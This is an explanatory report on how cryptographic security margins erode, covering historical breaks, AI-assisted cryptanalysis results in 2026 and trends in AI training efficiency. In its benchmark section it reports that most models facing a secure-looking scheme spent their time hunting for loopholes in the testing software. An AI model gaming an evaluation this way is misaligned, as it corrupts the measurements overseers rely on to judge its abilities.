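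Designers had wanted these fields for pairings, which can, for example, let people use someone's email address as an encryption key. Barbulescu, in *The quasi-polynomial algorithm*, recalls that pairings in characteristic 2 and 3 were the fastest available and that NIST and some companies were studying pairings for standards. The attack could have done much more damage if it had come a few years later. The main warning was an earlier result by Coppersmith, which had already made fields of characteristic 2 weaker than other fields of the same size. Fields of large prime characteristic, which many deployed systems relied on, did not suffer the same collapse.

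### MD5

MD5, a hash function Ron Rivest designed in 1991, produces 128-bit fingerprints, so finding a collision by chance takes about 2^64 attempts. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found collisions in its central component, using starting values that a real attacker could not choose, and advised against using MD5 in new systems that needed protection from collisions. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced collisions in the full function. Their attack took about an hour on a large IBM server and some 2^39 operations, a factor of 2^25 below the design target. Two years later a laptop could find a collision in a minute.

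People were slow to stop using MD5. In 2008 researchers used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. In 2012 investigators found Flame, a spying program on computers in the Middle East that used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as Microsoft software. The break came eight years after the first serious warning, and about eight more years passed before anyone discovered a real attack.

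### How often it happens

These four cases can't show how common sudden breaks are. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) provides the best count, following all 69 systems that entered the first round of NIST's post-quantum competition. By November 2023, researchers had broken 33 of them (48 percent). They had also broken 12 of the 48 that were still unbroken after the first round (25 percent), and 10 of the 28 that NIST selected for the second round (36 percent).

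Bernstein counted a system as broken if the smallest version in the original submission was known to be easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key. He excluded attacks that exploited a faulty implementation and attacks on later, modified versions. If it was unclear how difficult an attack was, he classed the system as unbroken.

That last rule could hide many failures, particularly among systems based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's threshold was 2^143 gates, or elementary logical operations. The designers of Kyber, the lattice system that NIST chose for general encryption, estimated that breaking its smallest version would take between 2^135 and 2^165 gates. NIST argued that memory access adds perhaps 20 to 40 bits to the difficulty, but Bernstein objects that NIST never properly defined this way of counting. Lattice attacks also improved every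 year from 2018 to 2023. The count predates the attacks that AI systems helped find in 2026 on the lattice-based signature scheme HAWK and other systems.

In other respects, the figures make matters look worse than they were. Many of the 69 were new designs that nobody had deployed, and *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) reports attacks on eight of them by the end of 2017, within days of their publication. Some designers repaired their systems, including the team behind the signature scheme Picnic. A competition also exposes failures that might otherwise stay hidden, and Bernstein (2024) can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without one.

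The publication dates in Bernstein's references make it possible to turn the count into rough yearly rates.

| Period | Unbroken at the start | Broken during the period | Chance per system per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 to January 2019 | 69 | 21 | 27% |
| February 2019 to December 2020 | 48 | 10 | 11% |
| January 2021 to October 2023 | 38 | 2 | 2% |

The two late failures were Rainbow and SIKE. None of the 33 breaks used quantum computing, although the purpose of the competition was resistance to quantum computers.

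### Testing the usual predictors

The yearly failure rate fell more than tenfold between the first period and the last, so youth predicts failure fairly well. But older systems have also been broken. SIDH was 11 years old when it was broken, MD5 was 13 and Rainbow was 17, while the exponent for discrete logarithms in characteristic 2 had gone 29 years without improvement. Part of the decline in the table may also reflect less attention from researchers. By 2021, NIST had dropped 18 of the 38 surviving systems, and few people had a reason to attack those. Among the 20 that NIST had kept, the yearly failure rate was nearly 4 percent.

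The effect of cryptanalysts' attention is hard to separate from the quality of the designs. Researchers broke only 2 of the 20 systems that survived the first round but that NIST then rejected, a lower rate than among the systems NIST selected. Bernstein calculates that, if failures were independent, a random choice would produce a result this bad less than 1% of the time. His possible explanations include that NIST favored fast systems, which tend to be weaker, and that cryptanalysts concentrated on the systems NIST had selected. Both could be true. If the second is, a system with few known attacks may have had few attackers, as Rainbow did between 2008 and the competition.

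Three of the four famous cases involved extra algebraic structure. SIKE published additional information about the secret, Rainbow added a layer to Oil and Vinegar, and small-characteristic fields have regularities that other fields lack. In each case the older or plainer problem remains unbroken. MD5 doesn't fit this pattern, and the lattice systems fit it even less well. They have plenty of structure, but none of the 12 that NIST took into the second round is counted as broken, compared with 10 of the other 16. Either their structure is harmless or nobody has yet found a way to exploit it, and we can't tell which from the record so far.

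In all four cases, the warning was a partial attack. Partial attacks also produce many false alarms, because researchers publish them against nearly every system they study, including AES and SHA-256. A partial attack is a more useful sign when it makes a sudden large gain or exploits a feature the full system also has. The 2017 result on lopsided SIDH and the 2020 attacks on Rainbow both fit this description, though this is much easier to see afterwards.

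### Adding jumps to a forecast

A forecaster can allow for sudden breaks by adding a yearly chance, λ, of a jump big enough to remove whatever margin is left. If the margin is m bits and the trend removes r bits a year, the chance that a claim still holds after T years is

(1 − λ)^T while T is less than m / r, and zero after that.

Averaging sudden jumps into the yearly trend is misleading. A 2 percent yearly chance of losing 80 bits averages 1.6 bits a year, but in any year most systems lose nothing and a few lose all 80. Extra margin therefore protects less against jumps than against a trend. Researchers carried out working attacks on 20 of the 33 broken systems in Bernstein's count. Of the other 13, only one had an estimated attack difficulty within 30 bits of the 128-bit target, so a reserve of 20 bits would have rescued one system in 33. Castryck recommends encrypting long-term secrets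 with two different systems together, and building software so that a broken system can be replaced quickly.

These data are too sparse to estimate λ precisely. Two breaks among 38 systems in under three years give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 7 percent a year. A claim's chance of escaping a jump for 20 years is 96 percent at the low end and 23 percent at the high end. This range assumes that systems fail independently, which they don't. Only five papers account for the ten systems broken between 2019 and 2020, and one of those papers broke four related systems at once.

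The record of a single well-tested system doesn't narrow the range. AES has been a standard for 25 years without a jump, but that record alone is compatible with a yearly chance as high as 11 percent. Most cryptographers would put the chance far lower, but they would be relying on their understanding of the design as well as its record. After seeing an 11-year-old system broken in an hour, Castryck asks whether the field underestimates the risk of a breakthrough even for factoring and discrete logarithms, the problems that protect most of the internet's public-key cryptography.

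## How automated research changes the rate at which attacks are found

People use a cryptographic system's age as a proxy for how much skilled effort has gone into breaking it, which is harder to measure. Rainbow went ten years without major new attacks, apparently because few people were trying to break it. Until 2026, nearly all the effort to break such systems came from a few specialists, who had to choose among hundreds of possible targets. AI models can now make serious attempts at a known price, so a system's survival before 2026 is weaker evidence of its strength than it seemed at the time.

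### Reputation and the supply of attempts

Specialists tend to work where they expect to succeed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once people call it hard, which makes the reputation partly self-fulfilling. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, using tools mathematicians already had. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard suggests that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

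Cryptography has the same problem. A failed attack on a famous cipher rarely makes a good paper, so a young researcher has good reason to work on something else. Few attacks then appear, which adds to the cipher's reputation for security.

AI models learn these reputations from what people have written. When an Anthropic researcher first asked the company's model, Claude, to improve on the best attacks against AES, it gave up early and said it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher replied with a single message, saying that models assume the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own setup to search for new ideas. It is much harder to persuade a human specialist to spend a year on a problem that looks hopeless.

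The searches that followed cost roughly $100,000 per result. At that price, searches of the same size for all 69 systems in the first round of NIST's post-quantum competition would cost about $7 million.

### HAWK, AES and LEA

HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, had reached the third round of a NIST competition for additional post-quantum signatures after two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, had improved the best known attack on HAWK in about 60 hours. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers had offered as a challenge, the expected work fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a loss of 26 bits, which is more than SHA-1 lost in 25 years.

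The attack roughly halves the number of bits of security, so larger versions of HAWK lose more bits, but they still have enough to make breaking them infeasible. Doubling the key size would restore the old level of security but remove much of HAWK's appeal, since its main advantage over rival schemes was efficiency.

As with SIKE and Rainbow, there had been a warning. Researchers had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether it could be found efficiently. Mythos found one, mainly by applying known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. The person supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. When attempts are easy to repeat, a single bad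 judgment no longer ends a line of research. In this case, one copy dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible before another made it work.

The AES result is more modest. It speeds up the best attack on 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, a loss of 8 to 10 bits of security. An attacker would still need about 2^89 operations, after getting the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. Earlier attacks had already reached seven rounds, so the new one comes no closer to covering the full cipher.

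The gain was far larger for LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that is part of an international standard. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent, where published work had needed 2^90 decryptions. The gains were less than tenfold on SHA-1 and two other well-known designs.

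These results roughly fit the idea that some systems had been protected because few people had studied them. An attack on the heavily studied AES improved by a few bits but remained infeasible, while attacking LEA went from infeasible to easy at the same number of rounds. But Anthropic published its strongest results and did not list the systems on which Mythos found nothing, so we can't calculate a success rate from them.

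Checking the AES attack took longer than finding it. Mythos found it in about a week, writing a billion tokens and receiving only a handful of prompts. Two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that the method was correct, partly because they had to learn the subject first. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a key.

Cryptographers depend on partial attacks as early warnings, and automated research could make those warnings less useful. Anyone can confirm a practical attack by running it, but a partial attack usually takes too much computation to run, so experts have to check it on paper. If models propose partial attacks faster than experts can check them, experts may be slow to find a real one among many false ones.

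### A test with a success rate

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test, giving five models 191 cryptographic schemes to attack, most of them entries in past NIST competitions. A model succeeded only if it wrote a program that defeated the scheme in a fresh trial, with the secret key held on a separate machine. Of the 49 schemes that people had already broken in practice, the models broke between 65 and 86 percent.

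The other 142 had no published attack that was fast enough to run in the test. The models broke 14 of them at full strength, but ten of these breaks exploited mistakes in the sample code, two exploited gaps in the specification, and only two exploited flaws in the design. For one of the two schemes with design flaws, SpoC, two models independently recovered the full secret key after asking it to encrypt two messages. For the other, KINDI, the designers had published a proof that they could safely omit a standard but slow precaution, and the model Mythos 5 found an attack that exposed an error in the proof.

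Two design flaws in 142 schemes is a low yield, especially since many of the schemes were rejected entries that had received little attention. But results on deliberately weakened versions suggest the yield could rise quickly. At the hardest of three weakened settings, Mythos 5 broke about eight schemes by genuine cryptanalysis, while each of the other models broke about one.

The 49 broken schemes also show how strongly a failed attack suggests that a scheme is secure. The best model failed to break 7 of them, so a scheme with a practical flaw of this kind would have about a one in seven chance of remaining unbroken in the test. SIKE was one of the 7. The models could identify the published attack on it but could not turn it into a working program in the time allowed.

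Even the one-in-seven figure probably overstates how well the models find undiscovered flaws, because they may have remembered published attacks. Fluri and colleagues therefore looked closely at AIMer, a Korean signature scheme whose weakness researchers had published only in May 2026, too late for the models' training data. Four of six models broke its core function in at least one setting, but none succeeded in the two hardest settings or rediscovered the strongest published method.

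Some failures also involved little cryptography. When a full-strength scheme looked secure, most models spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the testing software. Claude Opus 4.8 instead built its own copy of the scheme, tried a real attack and then conceded. A model's failure to break a scheme is almost no evidence that the scheme is secure if the model spent its time looking for loopholes.

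### A false hypothesis and an unusable algorithm

An automated search can also overturn a widely held belief about hardness without reducing the computation that any attack needs. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n variables can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis is that the worst-case time is exponential, meaning that for some constant c greater than zero, no algorithm can solve every formula of a standard type in fewer than 2^(cn) steps.

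Since around 2000, computer scientists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to prove results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem needs at least so much time". On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis by constructing an algorithm that, for every c > 0, takes less than 2^(cn) time once n is large enough. Anthropic also put forward an AI proof that the hypothesis is false, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

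Here, "eventually" means only for extremely large formulas. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the faster of OpenAI's two versions does nothing cleverer than try every choice until a formula has 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store such a formula, and the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula that anyone will ever solve.

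A computer can check the formal version of the proof, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended result. Szeider did this and found that it does, though with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

The refutation removes the premise of every conditional result based on the hypothesis, but real formulas take as much computation to solve as before. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation does not show that P = NP. Its main effect on a safety argument is indirect. Experts had built on the hypothesis for about 25 years, so its refutation is a reason to trust similar assumptions a little less. Other researchers have used the refutation to obtain attacks on some lattice systems that are slightly faster asymptotically.

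### Structured and unstructured lattices

NIST's competition did not settle whether the structure of lattice systems weakens their security. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure, at least for very large lattices.

A structured lattice repeats an algebraic pattern, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster. NIST's standards ML-KEM, which grew out of Kyber, and ML-DSA both use structured lattices. Each lattice consists of k blocks of size n, and the running time of the new algorithm grows roughly as

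n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed number of blocks this is quasi-polynomial, only a little faster than polynomial growth. Cryptographers had believed that the difficulty would grow much faster than that.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, found that the new method would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the standards, even under assumptions that favor the attacker. Kyber's designers had estimated that existing attacks on its smallest version take at most 2^165 operations, so the new method needs more than 2^800 times as many. The security margin depends on the attack that needs the fewest operations, so it has not changed. The formula gives an alarmingly low figure for the standards' block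 size of 256, 256^8 or 2^64 operations, only if one ignores k and sets every hidden constant to 1.

The standards are also protected because the new algorithm gains its advantage as blocks get bigger, while the standards reach higher security levels by adding more blocks of size 256. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now. Ryan, who works for the security company Trail of Bits, thinks a rushed replacement would be riskier than the algorithm.

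The review group now expects someone to improve the algorithm soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to attack real keys. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run. Discrete logarithms in small characteristic are an uncomfortable precedent, because a quasi-polynomial algorithm appeared there too, and practical records fell within the same few months. However, Antoine Joux could run those methods on an ordinary cluster in 2013, while nobody has a quantum computer that could run the current algorithm.

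Anthropic's researchers also looked at unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give an attacker less structure to exploit. They found no improved attack, quantum or classical, on the main systems of this type, and some of their other results strengthened the theory behind those systems. The review group counts this as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. A failed search is stronger evidence when the same searcher has just found a weakness in a closely related system, because lack of skill is then a less likely explanation for the failure.

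### The disclosures of December 2026

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for protecting American classified networks, urged the operators of those networks to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. In a joint statement with two other government offices, it disclosed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The officials said these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

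Paoletto (2026) notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not identify the affected systems or describe the discoveries. In its guidance, the agency told operators to remove several methods, but none had been approved for classified networks, and officials did not say that anyone had broken them. Edoardo Persichetti, who studies mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare".

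On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their work. The companies had found the weaknesses separately and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not connected with the lattice papers. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

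News reports drew fairly calm conclusions. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still wanted organizations to move quickly. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic collapse was imminent. These judgments rest on the word of people who have seen the findings, since nobody else can check them. As some further evidence, the companies have moved up the replacement of their own systems by several years, which suggests that they expect the security margin to shrink but don't think it has already gone.

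The disclosures leave everyone else unable to calculate the security margin of the affected systems. Breaking some deployed systems now takes less computation than the best published attack requires, but the public does not know how much less or which systems these are. Lenstra and Verheul told users to assume that unpublished work was many years ahead, and that advice looks less cautious now than when they wrote it.

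The disclosures also started an argument over whether such research should continue. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already shut down AI cryptography research at the companies and proposed rules for future work. Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, calls this unwise and expects it to fail.

Goldwasser accepts that researchers should be careful about what they publish, and that defenders need time when a discovery threatens systems in use. But she thinks slowing the research itself would be a mistake. Mathematical discoveries don't stay within one country or a few companies, so a pause would not stop an adversary from finding the same weaknesses. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

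The time a pause would gain depends on how far ahead the companies are. If rivals need two years to build comparable models, a pause might give defenders two years to replace weak systems. The pause would also stop defenders from testing the replacements with the best tools. Restrictions on the models can have a similar effect. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the safeguards on both models blocked the cryptanalysis tasks.

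### Faster losses or stronger evidence

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, expects many more breaks. He told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that AI would break some of the mathematics that secures the internet and that the December scare was only the start. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Cloudflare had received a private briefing, so Prince may know more than most commentators. Goldwasser is more hopeful about the same events, arguing that a system that withstands heavy attack by AI will deserve more trust than any earlier system did.

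An invented case shows how both could be right. Suppose there is an even chance that a new system has a flaw, and that finding it would take K years of expert work on average. If the search is equally likely to succeed at any moment, the chance that the flaw escapes a total effort of E expert-years is

exp(−E / K).

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a system has a flaw that would take 500 expert-years to find on average, with the same chance of success in each expert-year. Ten specialists who study the system for 20 years put in 200 expert-years. If they find nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls only to 40 percent, and the chance that they will find it in the following year is 0.8 percent. If AI raises the effort to 500 expert-years per year, the chance of finding it in that following year rises to about 25 percent.

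| Years of AI search survived | Chance that the flaw exists | Chance of a break in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25% |
| 1 | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 8% | 5% |
| 3 | 3% | 2% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.8% |

The yearly risk that a system is broken jumps about thirtyfold when AI begins searching for attacks. If four years then pass without a successful attack, the risk falls back to its earlier level, and by then there is far better evidence that the system is secure than 20 years of human study could provide. The estimate of 0.2 to 7 percent a year from NIST's competition predates AI search, so it is probably too low for the next few years, at least for systems that few people have studied.

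Real systems will improve their records more slowly than the table implies. The calculation treats every expert-year as an independent attempt, but models with similar training may share blind spots. The two models that broke SpoC sent it the same two queries, which is good evidence that the flaw is real but also suggests that the models search in similar ways. A second model's failure to find a flaw is therefore weaker evidence of security than a second expert's would be. Today's models also can't find a flaw that requires an idea beyond them, however long they search, so each much stronger model that arrives brings back part of the risk in the first row.

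The early risk matters most for claims that nobody can revise. If a website's cipher turns out to be weak, the owner can replace it and will have better grounds for choosing the next one. But what cryptographers learn later can't protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already archived.

Better evidence also requires people to publish their failed attacks. Outsiders can't fill in the table for a particular system without knowing how much effort went into attacking it with models, so the review group asked AI companies to disclose what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic's report that it found no improved attack on unstructured lattices is useful, but it would be much more useful with an estimate of the effort involved.

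## How fast the compute needed for a given AI capability falls

Cryptographic systems that weakened gradually mostly lost between 0.2 and 1.1 bits of security a year. For an AI developer on a fixed budget who wants to train a model with a given capability, the margin probably shrinks by 1.3 to 3 bits a year. Cheaper chips account for about 0.4 bits, and the rest comes from better algorithms, which reach the same capability with less compute. The range is wide because researchers have measured the algorithmic gains in several ways and got very different answers.

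### Two estimates of algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and others, 2024), an influential study, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text. Ho and his coauthors collected more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They started from scaling laws, existing formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it learned from. They then let size and text count for more in later models, and looked for the rate of increase that best fitted the data. Halving every eight months reduces the compute needed by 1.5 bits a year, where each bit is a factor of two.

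Newer models also tend to be bigger, so it is hard to tell how much of their improvement came from better methods. The 2024 work implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, an average of 1.3 bits a year. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for the link between size and date could cut that gain about tenfold, which would lower the average to 1 bit a year.

Loss is also only an indirect sign of what a model can do. Ho and colleagues therefore based their 2025 estimate on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. A single benchmark covers only a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 percent. To join many benchmarks together, they assumed that a model's score follows

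score = σ( α_b · (C_m − D_b) ),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, α_b how steeply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which put all the models on one scale even though many had never taken the same test. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

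With such a scale, researchers can compare how much training compute models from different years needed for the same capability. This comparison gives the sixfold yearly gain, or 2.6 bits. The gain is less certain than the scale, because companies often keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to guess. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate the compute of recent models more than that of older ones, efficiency has improved faster than they think.

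### Gains that depend on scale

Both estimates give a single yearly factor for training runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this is probably wrong. They trained small language models with and without improvements from the past decade and measured how much compute each one saved. Most individual changes made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, well below the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. The researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, even after adding improvements that others had measured.

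The gains are much larger in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target for loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. By their extrapolation, switching designs cut the compute needed at the scale of 2023 by a factor of about 350, and a better balance between model size and training data cut it by another factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88 percent of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023.

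Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with a lot of compute more than small ones. Small developers can still benefit, because the size of a saving depends on the capability they are trying to reach. If an old method needs an enormous training run to reach some capability, a new method that works best at scale can save a large share of that run, including for a small developer who copies it. The capability then takes a smaller run, so the next method of this kind will save less. The compute needed for a fixed capability should therefore fall quickly at first and more slowly later.

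*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, might make training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. Davidson also shows how a company could overstate its yearly progress. If its 2026 model takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the methods of 2025 would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, the apparent gain is about 3.3-fold. But at the previous year's 10^25 FLOP, the new methods might only match what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain. The difference is 0.4 bits, which is small because only a year of growth in compute separates the two models. An estimate that spans ten years could be much further off.

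Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured what a small developer could gain from published work alone. They combined public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with at most 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 0.9 bits a year.

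This is perhaps the best available figure for an actor with little money and no trade secrets, but it covers only small models and fairly easy tests. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering matters less for big models, which have room to learn from almost anything. They also argue that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't detect.

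### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

Hardware has improved more slowly than algorithms. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that computing per dollar on AI chips was improving by about 30 percent a year, or 0.4 bits, somewhat slower than the 0.6 bits a year that Wiener measured for DES-cracking chips in the 1990s. Chips have also gained speed from less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI found that they run about ten times as fast with 16-bit numbers on specialized circuits as with ordinary 32-bit numbers. That is a gain of more than three bits, but developers can make a given switch only once.

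At least among the largest developers, budgets have grown faster than chips have improved. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. That is 2 bits a year, about 0.4 of which comes from chip prices. Algorithms add 2.6 bits, for a total of 4.6 bits a year. Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for gains in algorithmic efficiency, therefore grew about 25-fold a year for the largest developers. The 4.6 bits are more than three times the yearly loss that Lenstra and Verheul allowed for RSA.

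The growth in training compute may not have lasted. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, and growth of 4.1-fold a year from 2023 would have brought leading models above 10^27 by 2026. Yet Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. These models are far more capable than GPT-4 but used at most five times its compute, so most of the improvement must have come from better methods, as Kaplan says it has in recent years.

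### Routes around the main training run

Most estimates of efficiency describe pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training process rewards its successes. This later stage can make a large difference to capability. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, they are 0.74 units apart, or about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

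The timing fits a wider acceleration. Epoch AI found that the top score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, appeared at roughly that time. A separate Epoch AI analysis of four measures found no acceleration in one, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not trained their models much for such conditions, so the speed-up may be smaller for abilities that nobody is trying to improve.

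Some improvements to a model after pretraining take very little compute, and people can apply them long after its release. In 2023, Davidson and others surveyed such improvements, including better prompts, access to tools and small amounts of extra training. Most raised benchmark scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by as much as a twentyfold increase. Any further training typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original run. A fivefold increase is 2.3 bits, or nearly a year of algorithmic progress at the fast rate.

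Distillation takes less compute because a developer trains a small model on the answers of a stronger one, and so avoids repeating most of the work that made the stronger model good. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its much larger model R1. The small model solved 73 percent of the problems in a well-known mathematics contest. A model of the same size that DeepSeek improved with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of distillation solved 47 percent. Distillation works only if somebody has already trained the strong model and others can get its answers.

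People can also use more compute when they run a model, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. A criminal who needs one good answer can often afford a hundred times the usual compute, which a company with millions of customers can't easily afford for every answer. Estimates of training compute leave out this extra compute, so they understate what a weaker model can do for a patient user.

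Efficiency can also improve suddenly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set quality in the shortest time. The record usually falls by a few percent or less. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut it from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds with a single method, which gives the model hints based on short sequences of words. That is a gain of 2.6 bits, as much as the fast estimate for a whole year. The method may do little for large models, though.

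### The break in OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki wanted to give developers a common measure for safety standards. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

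Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year at first and by 17 percent a year after the change. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as 4 to 10. Under ordinary scaling laws, steady growth in compute should make loss fall more and more slowly.

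We can't tell from the record whether the sevenfold change reflects a sevenfold increase in algorithmic progress, because loss depends on compute as well as methods, and OpenAI did not publish the compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP, which would help to separate the effects of compute and methods.

The measurements may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. The test sample is small too, but Mowshowitz still thinks the break is probably real. Comparisons between companies are even harder because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict (Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

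If the break is real, it may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. An OpenAI executive described the model that appeared around the time of the break as the result of two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied the accumulated improvements and a large amount of unused compute within a few months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

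The record fits this account fairly well. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 and that its decline then sped up less clearly than OpenAI's, as one would expect if much of OpenAI's jump was catching up. If so, the sensible figure is the average slope over the whole record, between 0.04 and 0.05 a year. That is about twice the slope before 2026 and less than a third of the slope since.

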